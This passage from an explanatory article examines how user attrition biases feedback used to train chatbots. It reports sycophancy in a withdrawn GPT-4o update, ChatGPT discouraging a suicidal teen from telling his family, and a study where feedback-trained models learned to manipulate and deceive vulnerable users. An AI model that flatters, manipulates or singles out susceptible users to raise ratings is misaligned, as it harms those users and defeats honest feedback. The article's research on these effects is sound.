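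Kireyev avoids this problem by using the randomness of language models. They choose words partly by chance, so the same model can decline a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, one request for an episode of a cartoon series appears word for word in ten conversations with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which declined it nine times and answered it once. When the requests are the same, chance largely decides which users get an answer, much as in a randomised experiment.

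Exact duplicates are too rare to rely on alone, so the full method works like this:

1. Keep the conversations whose first message got more than a minimal risk score from an automatic moderation tool, since models rarely decline other requests.
2. Have a language model judge whether the first reply declined the request.
3. Describe each request by its risk score and by 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.
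4. From these descriptions, predict how likely the assistant was to decline each request, and how likely the user was to write again if it answered.
5. For each declined request, subtract the predicted chance of another message from what happened (1 if the user wrote again, 0 if not), and average the results.
6. Correct this average for errors in the predictions, using answered requests that resemble the declined ones.

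In one conversation about the cartoon, the predicted chance that the user would write again after an answer was 29%. The model declined and the user stopped, so this conversation counts as −0.29. In the conversation where the model answered, the predicted chance was 37%, but that user stopped too. This suggests that the predictions were somewhat too high, so this second conversation pulls the estimate back towards zero. Over all 36,410 conversations with this version, declining lowers the chance that the user writes again by an estimated 13.4 percentage points.

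### How many users stop

Kireyev made 19 estimates, because some models appear in more than one set of conversations. Thirteen of them, covering 11 models, had enough data to be reasonably precise. Seven of the 13 show a statistically significant loss:

| Model and conversations | Change in the share who write again (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
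| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, extra sample of risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

Most people with such requests stop after one reply even when the model answers, so these losses are a large share of the users who would have continued. Kireyev's figures imply that declining halved the share of users who wrote again to the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, from about 28% to 14%. Even the smallest loss in the table, for GPT-4o, is a fall from about 10% to 7%.

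The other six estimates show no clear effect, for different reasons. The estimate for GPT-4.1 mini is −0.2 points, with an interval of only −0.7 to 0.3, so any loss must have been very small. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is a gain of 8.2 points, but the interval runs from −5.9 to 22.2. A few persistent people can strongly influence such an estimate, and when Kireyev compared only conversations by different users, the gain shrank to 1.9 points. Most users who wrote again after GPT-3.5 Turbo declined were pressing the same request, so another message is not a sign of satisfaction.

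Adjusting for the content of requests changed the estimates substantially for some models. With Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users were 21 points less likely to write again after a declined request, but the adjusted loss was only 3 points and no longer statistically significant. With GPT-4o mini, the raw estimate for the risky sample was a gain of 2 points, while the adjusted estimate was a loss of about 5 points, which was also not significant. The estimates for the older GPT-4 versions changed far less.

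### How far the refusal result reaches

Kireyev's method assumes that the recorded description of a request captures everything that affects both the model's reply and the user's next step. If it misses something, such as a style of writing common among impatient users, the estimate could be wrong. For six of the 13 estimates, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of declining to overturn the result. The others are less secure. Kireyev also repeated the analysis with a different language model judging which replies were refusals. Six of the seven losses remained significant, but the one for Vicuna-13b did not. (This check did not allow for the same people appearing many times, so it makes the results look more certain than they are.)

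The models are also old. The LMSYS conversations date from 2023, and the most recent WildChat ones, with GPT-4.1 mini, are from mid-2025. The estimated loss fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points across the three GPT-4 versions, but the intervals overlap too much to establish a trend. Today's assistants may decline requests in ways that bother users either less or more than these models did.

Both websites attracted enthusiasts and people testing models, and Kireyev warns against applying the percentages to consumer products. The effect depends on who is asking. For the same version of GPT-4o on the same website, the loss was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the extra sample of risky requests. The method also works only when a model is inconsistent about which similar requests it declines. Llama 2 declined 68% of risky requests, and its refusals were so predictable that there were too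 few comparable answers for a precise estimate.

The study's most important limitation for understanding attrition is that it measures whether people leave a conversation, not whether they leave the product. Someone who stops after a declined request may return the next day with a different question. The result does show that users can respond to a single reply by supplying less data, which the feedback loop in the mathematical models requires.

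An assistant should decline many of these requests, so training a model to keep people writing would penalise appropriate refusals, as Meta's reward model sometimes did.

### Failures before people abandon a chatbot

An older study, *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies* (Li, Yeh and colleagues, 2020), followed users beyond the end of a conversation. It analysed three months of conversations from 2017, comprising 17,136 exchanges between 1,685 users and a Taiwanese bank's chatbot that gave out information about exchange rates, credit cards and loans. In 9.4% of the exchanges, the conversation failed to progress because the chatbot did not understand the user or misunderstood them. Almost all failures occurred when people typed their own words instead of pressing a button.

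The researchers counted users as having abandoned the chatbot if they had been away for more than 10 days. This is a short period, but when the researchers checked it against the data, 94.5% of the users who had been away that long by the end of June did not return in the remaining month or more of the log.

Kireyev cites this study as finding that a single failure preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments, and three or fewer preceded 90%. Both figures match the original, but they cover only users who left after one or more failures in a row, so 45% is not the chance that a user leaves after one failure. That chance was 14.9% at the first failure and 25.9% at the second.

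The two sets of figures are consistent. A user is more likely to leave after a second failure than after a first, but more users leave after a first because far more users have one. If 1,000 users have a first failure and 380 of them stay and immediately have another, about 149 leave after the first and 98 after the second.

Some of these users would have left anyway, since a person who wants one exchange rate has little reason to come back within 10 days. The 14.9% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many people the first failure drove away. The results also can't show how often users give up on a modern assistant, because the 2017 chatbot recognised only a limited set of requests, whereas a modern assistant rarely misinterprets a question but can give a fluent wrong answer.

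Users who had experienced four or more failures in a row were less likely to leave at the next one than those who had experienced two or three. Li and colleagues suggest that people who stayed through four failures were more willing to keep trying. If so, a company that studied only the users with the longest runs of failures would underestimate how quickly people give up.

Li and colleagues also looked for signs that a user was about to abandon the chatbot. Across all failures, users changed the subject more often than they reworded their message, but just before they left, rewording was more common. A reworded message can therefore be the last useful feedback a company gets from a user, and researchers have tried to turn such messages into training data.

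### Turning follow-up messages into training data

Users rarely press a thumbs-down button, but they often react in the conversation, for instance by pointing out a mistake or asking for a shorter version. In *WildFeedback* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, developed an early method for extracting such reactions automatically. They took the 148,715 WildChat conversations in which the user had sent more than one message and used GPT-4 to check each message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447.

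To make training examples, Shi and colleagues paired answers that had displeased users with better ones, which GPT-4 wrote after summarising what each user seemed to want. This produced 20,281 pairs. (For some versions of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers.) On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, the small model Phi 3 won 24.3% of comparisons before training on the pairs and 34.9% afterwards. But training instead on a standard set of prompts, with GPT-4 writing and ranking the answers, raised the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement did not require users' feedback.

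Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of the feedback helps. For conversations in which a user had reacted negatively, they had GPT-4o mini write two new answers to the original question, one using the old answer and the user's reaction and one using only the question. They then trained two small models on 20,000 examples of one kind or the other.

| Training data, from WildChat | Vicuna-7b on MT-Bench | Vicuna-7b on WildBench | Mistral-7b on MT-Bench | Mistral-7b on WildBench |
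|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to randomly chosen questions | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers where the user had reacted negatively, written without the reaction | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the reaction | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the reaction helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but hurt on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more demanding. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely. They conclude that users' feedback is a noisy source of training data. Praise was noisy too, since some came from users who were pleased that a model had gone along with an inappropriate request.

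Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) got better results by filtering the feedback and accounting for who gave it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, they first sorted the user messages in WildChat conversations with more than one message. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% retried the same task with some feedback, 5% repeated the request without feedback, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

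Jin and colleagues then used the feedback in two ways. In the first, a model used the user's next message to rewrite the unsatisfactory answer, and the researchers trained the assistant to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, a language model summarised each person's preferences from their earlier conversations, and a reward model used the summary to choose between new answers. The second method can learn from a request even if the user didn't react to the answer, as long as the company already knows something about the user.

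Ten people compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, and preferred the trained models' answers 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% for the second. Quality filtering raised the first method's gain in an automated comparison from 2.5 to about 23 percentage points. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from 10 users.

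### What the feedback adds

The most recent study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), disputes the conclusion that feedback is mostly noise. It argues that the earlier tests relied on automated judges that fail to recognise improvements from feedback.

The first experiment used questions where the right answer was known. A model introduced a specific error, such as reversing cause and effect, into answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly about mathematics and code. The model that introduced the errors was not o3. A model then tried to improve each damaged answer, either with or without simulated feedback that explained how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. In a smaller test, telling it only that the answer was wrong helped by about three percentage points.

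The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Before choosing them, they removed feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. About half the feedback failed this test. With the rest, the results were:

| Model improving the answer | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
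|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for the planted errors. An automated judge decided whether each new answer addressed what the user had said, which favors a model that has read the user's message. The judge's decisions agreed well with a human check for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but only weakly for real feedback (0.24). The study also improved individual answers without training a model on them, so it does not directly overturn Liu and colleagues' training results.

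Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared that answer with the one that had not fixed it. For real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected answer only 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% when Qwen3-8B had. Otherwise, it chose the other answer or called a tie. The researchers found that models were worse at judging answers when they could not find the error themselves.

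This matters for attrition because a company might hope to use a language model's judgements in place of those missing from users who left. If the assistant wrongly says that a cold remedy is safe with blood-pressure tablets, a similar model may well make the same mistake when judging the answer. The correction has to come from someone who knows better, such as Ines after her visit to the pharmacist.

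### Users who never write again

In all four studies, the evidence of bad answers comes mainly from what users write next. Someone who gets a bad answer and closes the app is therefore missing from the feedback, however good the method for extracting it.

| Study | What a user has to do to supply feedback |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Send more than one message and show satisfaction or dissatisfaction |
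| Liu and colleagues | React negatively in a later message |
| Jin and colleagues | Have at least three conversations and give meaningful feedback |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | React negatively in a later message, in a way that applies to other users too |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge a different selection bias. They warn that their data may contain too few satisfied users, because dissatisfied people are more likely to give feedback. That is true of the people who wrote again, but dissatisfied people as a whole may not be overrepresented, since an unknown number of them left after the first answer.

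Jin and colleagues require at least three conversations per user, which is reasonable for learning someone's preferences but excludes everyone who tried the chatbot once or twice and gave up. Their main automated test is even more selective, using 100 people who each had at least 10 conversations and gave substantial feedback. A model could get worse for people who tend to leave early without its score on that test changing.

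In the conversations behind Kireyev's 13 main estimates, the assistants declined 22,242 opening requests. Users sent another message in only 3,046 cases (14%), and 395 of those messages were empty. Of the rest, about 78% pressed the same request, and 8% complained without pressing it. Even if a company counted all of these as negative feedback, it would have feedback on only about one declined request in ten. Just 1% of the users plainly complained. Many of the silent users would have stopped after any reply, so not all of them were dissatisfied, but the feedback doesn't show which ones were.

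The gap can also distort conclusions about what users dislike. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common among replies that drew negative feedback as among others. They concluded that users generally react to unsatisfactory answers rather than to refusals. But a reply can draw feedback only if the user writes again, and Kireyev found that with several models, a refusal made users much less likely to do so. Refusals could therefore displease many users and still be rare among the replies that draw negative feedback.

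Later messages come from an even more selected group. Jin and colleagues found that 83% of user messages after the fifth turn of a conversation were renewed attempts with feedback. By then, people whose problem was solved had mostly finished and impatient people had given up, leaving those who still wanted something and were willing to keep asking. The high percentage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant's answers got worse as conversations went on.

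### Why feedback is negative in chats and positive on eBay

Feedback in chatbot conversations is mostly negative, while almost all eBay ratings are positive and many disappointed buyers say nothing. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the share of negative feedback depends on how often satisfied people respond as well as how often dissatisfied people do.

Suppose that 1,000 people use a chatbot and 1,000 buy something on a marketplace, and that 200 in each group have a bad experience:

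| | Chatbot | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied people who say so | 60 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Satisfied people who say so | 10 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| Share of feedback that is negative | 86% | 0.7% |
| Share of dissatisfied people who say nothing | 70% | 98% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that feedback can be overwhelmingly negative while most dissatisfied people give none. Most conversations in real logs also contain no feedback. Among conversations with more than one message, Shi and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 9%, signs of satisfaction in 4%, and neither in about 87%. These figures leave out people who sent only one message.

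Chatbot users and eBay buyers also have different reasons to respond. A chatbot user who points out a mistake may get a better answer within seconds, but gains nothing by saying thank you. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because users end the conversation once they are satisfied. An eBay rating comes after the sale and mainly informs other buyers. A buyer's private message to the seller is more like a follow-up message to a chatbot, and about half the buyers who sent one after a purchase used negative language.

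So the two kinds of evidence are compatible, but the logs do not confirm that dissatisfied users usually leave without complaining. To confirm that, researchers would need to know how many of the people who stopped were dissatisfied. Kireyev's design could help, because it works for any feature of an answer that varies when people make the same request. If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, researchers could compare how many users write again after right and wrong answers. This would still miss errors that users discover only later, as Ines did.

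## Chatbots tuned on user ratings and return rates

When a user stops writing, a company can treat the silence as negative feedback on the chatbot's last message. Chai Research did this on its companion app, where millions of people a day chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the method in detail and is the clearest published account of a company tuning a chatbot for engagement.

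### How Chai selected replies

Chai used a version of GPT-J, a small language model, with extra training on novels. It then trained a reward model on records of what users did after each reply. The team tried three kinds of label:

| Label | When a reply counts as good |
|---|---|
| Continuation | The user sends at least a set number of further messages |
| Retry | The user does not press the button that asks for a different reply |
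| Stars | The user gives the reply at least a set number of stars, out of four |

The continuation setting that worked best counted a reply as good if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight would count as good and the last two as bad.

Chai asked for star ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to avoid one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%. One trained to seek four-star replies had no clear effect, presumably because most rated replies already got four stars.

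The reward model filtered the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself. Whenever a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed only the highest-scoring one.

Chai tested each filter on a random group of users against a group without one. Most tests measured conversation length over about twelve hours. For the most promising filters, the team also followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 people in each group. These are the results of one thirty-day test, relative to having no filter:

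| What the filter predicts | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative changes, and the paper does not give the underlying rates. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best filter would have raised that to 13%, leaving 87% inactive.

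The thirty-day test does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that lengthening conversations by up to 70% "translates to" the gain in retention. The filter with the largest gain in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The filter that hardly lengthened them raised retention twice as much as the one that lengthened them most. Even on an app built for entertainment, less annoying replies seem to have brought people back more than longer conversations did.

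### What Chai's labels reward

Irvine and colleagues do not report asking people why they left, and they did not measure whether the app benefited anyone. They assume that users who find the replies captivating will talk longer and return more often.

Chai's training data does capture departures, but crudely. If Ines had been using this app, the continuation label would have marked the wrong answer about her cold remedy as bad. But it would also have marked the correct answer to the contented stranger as bad, because that conversation ended too. A filter trained this way learns to avoid replies that people tend to stop after, probably including a good-night message and a suggestion to call a friend.

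The data also come disproportionately from people who talk to the app for hours, because every reply is a separate training example. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. At those rates, the 12 longest of every 1,000 conversations would contain over 6,000 messages in total, while the shortest 500 would contain at most 5,000. When Chai measured average conversation length, it reasonably left out conversations of more than 100 messages, since a few enormous ones would make the average unstable. As a result, its length figures could not show a rise in very heavy use.

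The retention figures themselves are free of attrition bias because Chai counted everyone who started. Chai also planned to alternate between retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, which is the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues modelled. But Chai's paper covers only a filter trained once, so it cannot show how repeated retraining would have affected the mix of users.

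### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI has published two accounts of the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds much about what happened inside the company. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI began to track how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the newspaper that this was controversial at the time, because researchers did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important yardstick. The update then went as follows:

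1. Engineers combined several changes to GPT-4o, the model that people got by default. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others concerned the chatbot's memory and fresher data.
2. They made many versions, picked a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in A/B tests.
3. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.
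4. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said that it felt off. It was too keen to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.
5. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24 and finishing the next day.
6. Vocal users complained immediately. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

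OpenAI acknowledges that it was wrong to favor good test results over the doubts of its expert testers. Its published guidelines discouraged sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), but the company had no pre-release test for it.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 7 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 8. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for 30%, the flattering one wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The flattering answer wins whenever the ratings count for more than 25%, even if nobody intended the model to flatter people.

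An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But HH had also done well on daily return rates, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. That measure may still be too short-term, since short tests can mislead.

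### Whether departures caused the error

The GPT-4o case is good evidence that ratings and return rates can both favour a version that the company soon judges harmful, but it does not show that attrition bias was the reason. People who found flattery grating may have quit ChatGPT before April 2025, leaving the ratings to those who enjoyed it, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper reports any data on this.

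The A/B test even suggests the opposite. If more people came back each day with HH than with the other versions, fewer were missing from its data. The complaints that led to the rollback also came from people who were still using ChatGPT, so OpenAI learned of its mistake within days through what Hirschman calls voice (complaining) rather than exit (leaving).

A simpler explanation is that people enjoy flattery in the moment, whether or not it is good for them. The test users and the people who complained may also have been different people. If 90% of users mildly enjoy an update and 10% hate it, the update can easily win an A/B test and still draw many complaints on social media.

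### Harmed users who returned every day

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The chatbot assured a mother in Maine that she could communicate with spirits, and it told a recruiter in Toronto that his formula could break the internet. In March 2025, Adam Raine, a teenager in California who had signed up for help with schoolwork, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and he died in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family.

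HH cannot have caused most of this, because it was available for only a few days. OpenAI replaced it with a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also implicitly criticised when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Throughout that spring and summer, some of the people worst affected used ChatGPT daily for many hours at a time, and each day they came back counts as a success in a return rate.

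Such harm would be hard to detect in a return rate even if it did drive people away. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Suppose a company tests an update on 100,000 people, half of whom would normally return the next day, and the update triggers a crisis in 70 of them. The return rate would change by less than 0.04 percentage points whether all 70 stayed away or all 70 came back, while chance alone typically changes it by about 0.16 points.

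OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. One of its first warnings came in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. A tally of positive and negative messages would have counted these emails as positive.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In the same month, researchers from OpenAI and MIT published the trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence. Fang and colleagues asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

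Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Heavier users socialised less with other people by the end of the study and showed more signs of compulsive use.

The original paper reported several differences between the randomly assigned groups. For example, people who used a voice version were less lonely than those who typed, for the same amount of use. A revised abstract from Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Loneliness still correlated with how much people chose to use the chatbot, but that correlation cannot show that the use made them lonelier.

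The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause.

Attrition may be a problem here too, because the 981 people are the final set of participants and exclude anyone who dropped out. The real link between use and loneliness is stronger than reported if the people who quit were heavy users who felt worse, and weaker if they were lonely people who barely used the chatbot.

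*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial alongside an automated analysis of more than three million real conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average over all users could therefore look healthy even if a few people were becoming very dependent.

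After the trial, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was set aside until reports of severe effects emerged months later. Their criticism of the evidence was reasonable, but a break reminder is so mild that it hardly needs proof of causation. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025.

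### Liking an assistant and benefiting from it

Experiments can measure separately whether people like an assistant and whether it does them good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or other harm. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and to repair the relationship. Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic versions.

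Some effects of sycophantic AI build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for more than half of the difference. The shift is modest, but a company that measured only usage would count it as an improvement.

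Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a similar result from a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults. Talking to a chatbot made people feel better about the conversation but may have left them lonelier.

In a month-long British experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that people came to want an AI more while liking it less. Appeal and attachment were both highest for a moderately warm AI, and lower for very warm and cold ones. A company that adjusted warmth until people liked the product best would therefore end up near the setting that also made them most attached.

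*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, found no direct link between preference and well-being among 52 users of the companion app Replika over 21 days, though a sample this small could easily have missed a weak correlation. It did find that users who expressed distress or spoke badly of themselves tended to like the chatbot more.

The evidence is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings with advice from AI. The advice was sycophantic, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. On average, they seem to have used the helpful information in it and discounted the flattery. When the researchers made the advice more sycophantic, people converged less. The researchers also found that market forces are not pushing models towards more sycophancy.

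Most of the worrying results concern personal advice and companionship, where people have no quick way to check whether a conversation helped. Ratings are probably a better guide to benefit in programming, where users can run the code, although code that runs can still contain mistakes that nobody notices for months.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead users

Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude found the same tension in real ratings. Users gave above-average approval to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma and colleagues also analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations to see how common the problem was. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable.

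Some users asked Claude to write their romantic messages, and it supplied the text, emojis and advice to wait three to four hours before sending. They appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next instruction. Some later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

The researchers usually could not observe people's actual beliefs and actions, so they could assess only what a conversation might lead to. They also acknowledge that high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, not just a lapse that people would regret.

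Using fewer user ratings would not necessarily solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it still sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to mislead.

The rated conversations may also show the effects of attrition. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe potential to distort rose, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues say one possible explanation is a change in who gives feedback. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations, or 2%, are of this kind. If the people who supplied 200 of the others stop using the product, the share rises to 20 of 800, or 2.5%, even though the assistant behaves as before. The data are not enough to tell this effect apart from a real change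 in the model or growing trust in AI.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

An average rating can also hide differences in how an assistant treats different users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

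A small calculation shows why training can favour this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and all users approve of honest answers 60% of the time. The vulnerable users always approve of manipulative answers, while the others approve of them 30% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Approvals from 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 600 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 20 + 294 = 314 |
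| Manipulative only with the 20 vulnerable users | 20 + 588 = 608 |

Manipulating every user would sharply lower ratings, so training would quickly eliminate it. Manipulating only targeted users brings in eight more approvals than honesty does, which raises the approval rate from 60% to 60.8%. A company might well be pleased with that increase.

If the 20 vulnerable users then talked to the assistant ten times as often as other people, they would supply 200 of every 1,180 conversations, or 17%, and the incentive to target them would grow with each round of training. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not model people using a product more or leaving it. The experiment also used 2024 models and simulated users, so it shows that the incentive can lead a model to target vulnerable users, but not that any company's assistant has learned to do so.

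### The case for return rates

OpenAI defended its use of return rates in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It says less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it says this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

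This argument is stronger than it may seem. Ines discovered the mistake after her conversation, so of the signals companies routinely collect, only the return rate would have reflected her bad experience. Chai's results also support the distinction between time and returns, since the filter that lengthened conversations the least raised retention a great deal.

OpenAI adds a commercial reason, that people who get real help will stay subscribed long term. By contrast, *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that usage-based pricing and retention goals reward quick, smooth, satisfying conversations, and that companies rarely measure anything longer-term.

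A user's return is a good sign when they can judge whether the assistant helped them and could easily do without it. Neither condition holds for someone who believes a chatbot's claim that reality is a simulation and talks to it all night. Return rates can therefore be useful evidence about the typical user, as long as the company looks for harm in some other way.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and would block a launch over a model's personality even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, though volunteers are current users and probably more enthusiastic than most. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it could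 not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Because this goal didn't measure return rate, OpenAI could meet it by adding new users even if existing users left faster than before. The company set the goal even though it had already seen a version do better on usage and cause harm. The investigation doesn't establish whether the goal affected how OpenAI trained its models.

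### The protest over GPT-4o's retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it planned to shut down GPT-4o. Users attached to the older model protested, and within days Altman restored it for paying customers, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

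OpenAI eventually set February 13, 2026 as the date for retiring GPT-4o. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, or about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate. Users begged Altman to keep it, and when he appeared on a podcast, the hosts said thousands of messages about it were arriving in the live chat. Some users tried to build their own copies, using the original model to train them.

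OpenAI retired GPT-4o as planned, but said it had considered feedback from people who preferred that model's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of the newer models can choose a "friendly" style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

GPT-4o did not necessarily harm the users who grew attached to it. A clinical psychologist told Fortune that a friendly chatbot could help some people, such as those who are shunned by others, to practise social skills, while other people might grieve for it as they would for a friend. OpenAI may have been right to offer more warmth as an option.

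Still, these users were campaigning to keep a product they wanted, and OpenAI was listening to them. People who had quit ChatGPT over its flattery the previous spring had little reason to campaign about the personality of its next model, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people quit for that reason.

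## Statistical corrections for missing users

Survey researchers have studied for decades how to draw conclusions when some people drop out. Some of their methods produce a corrected average, which requires an assumption about the missing people. Others require weaker assumptions but give only a range for the average.

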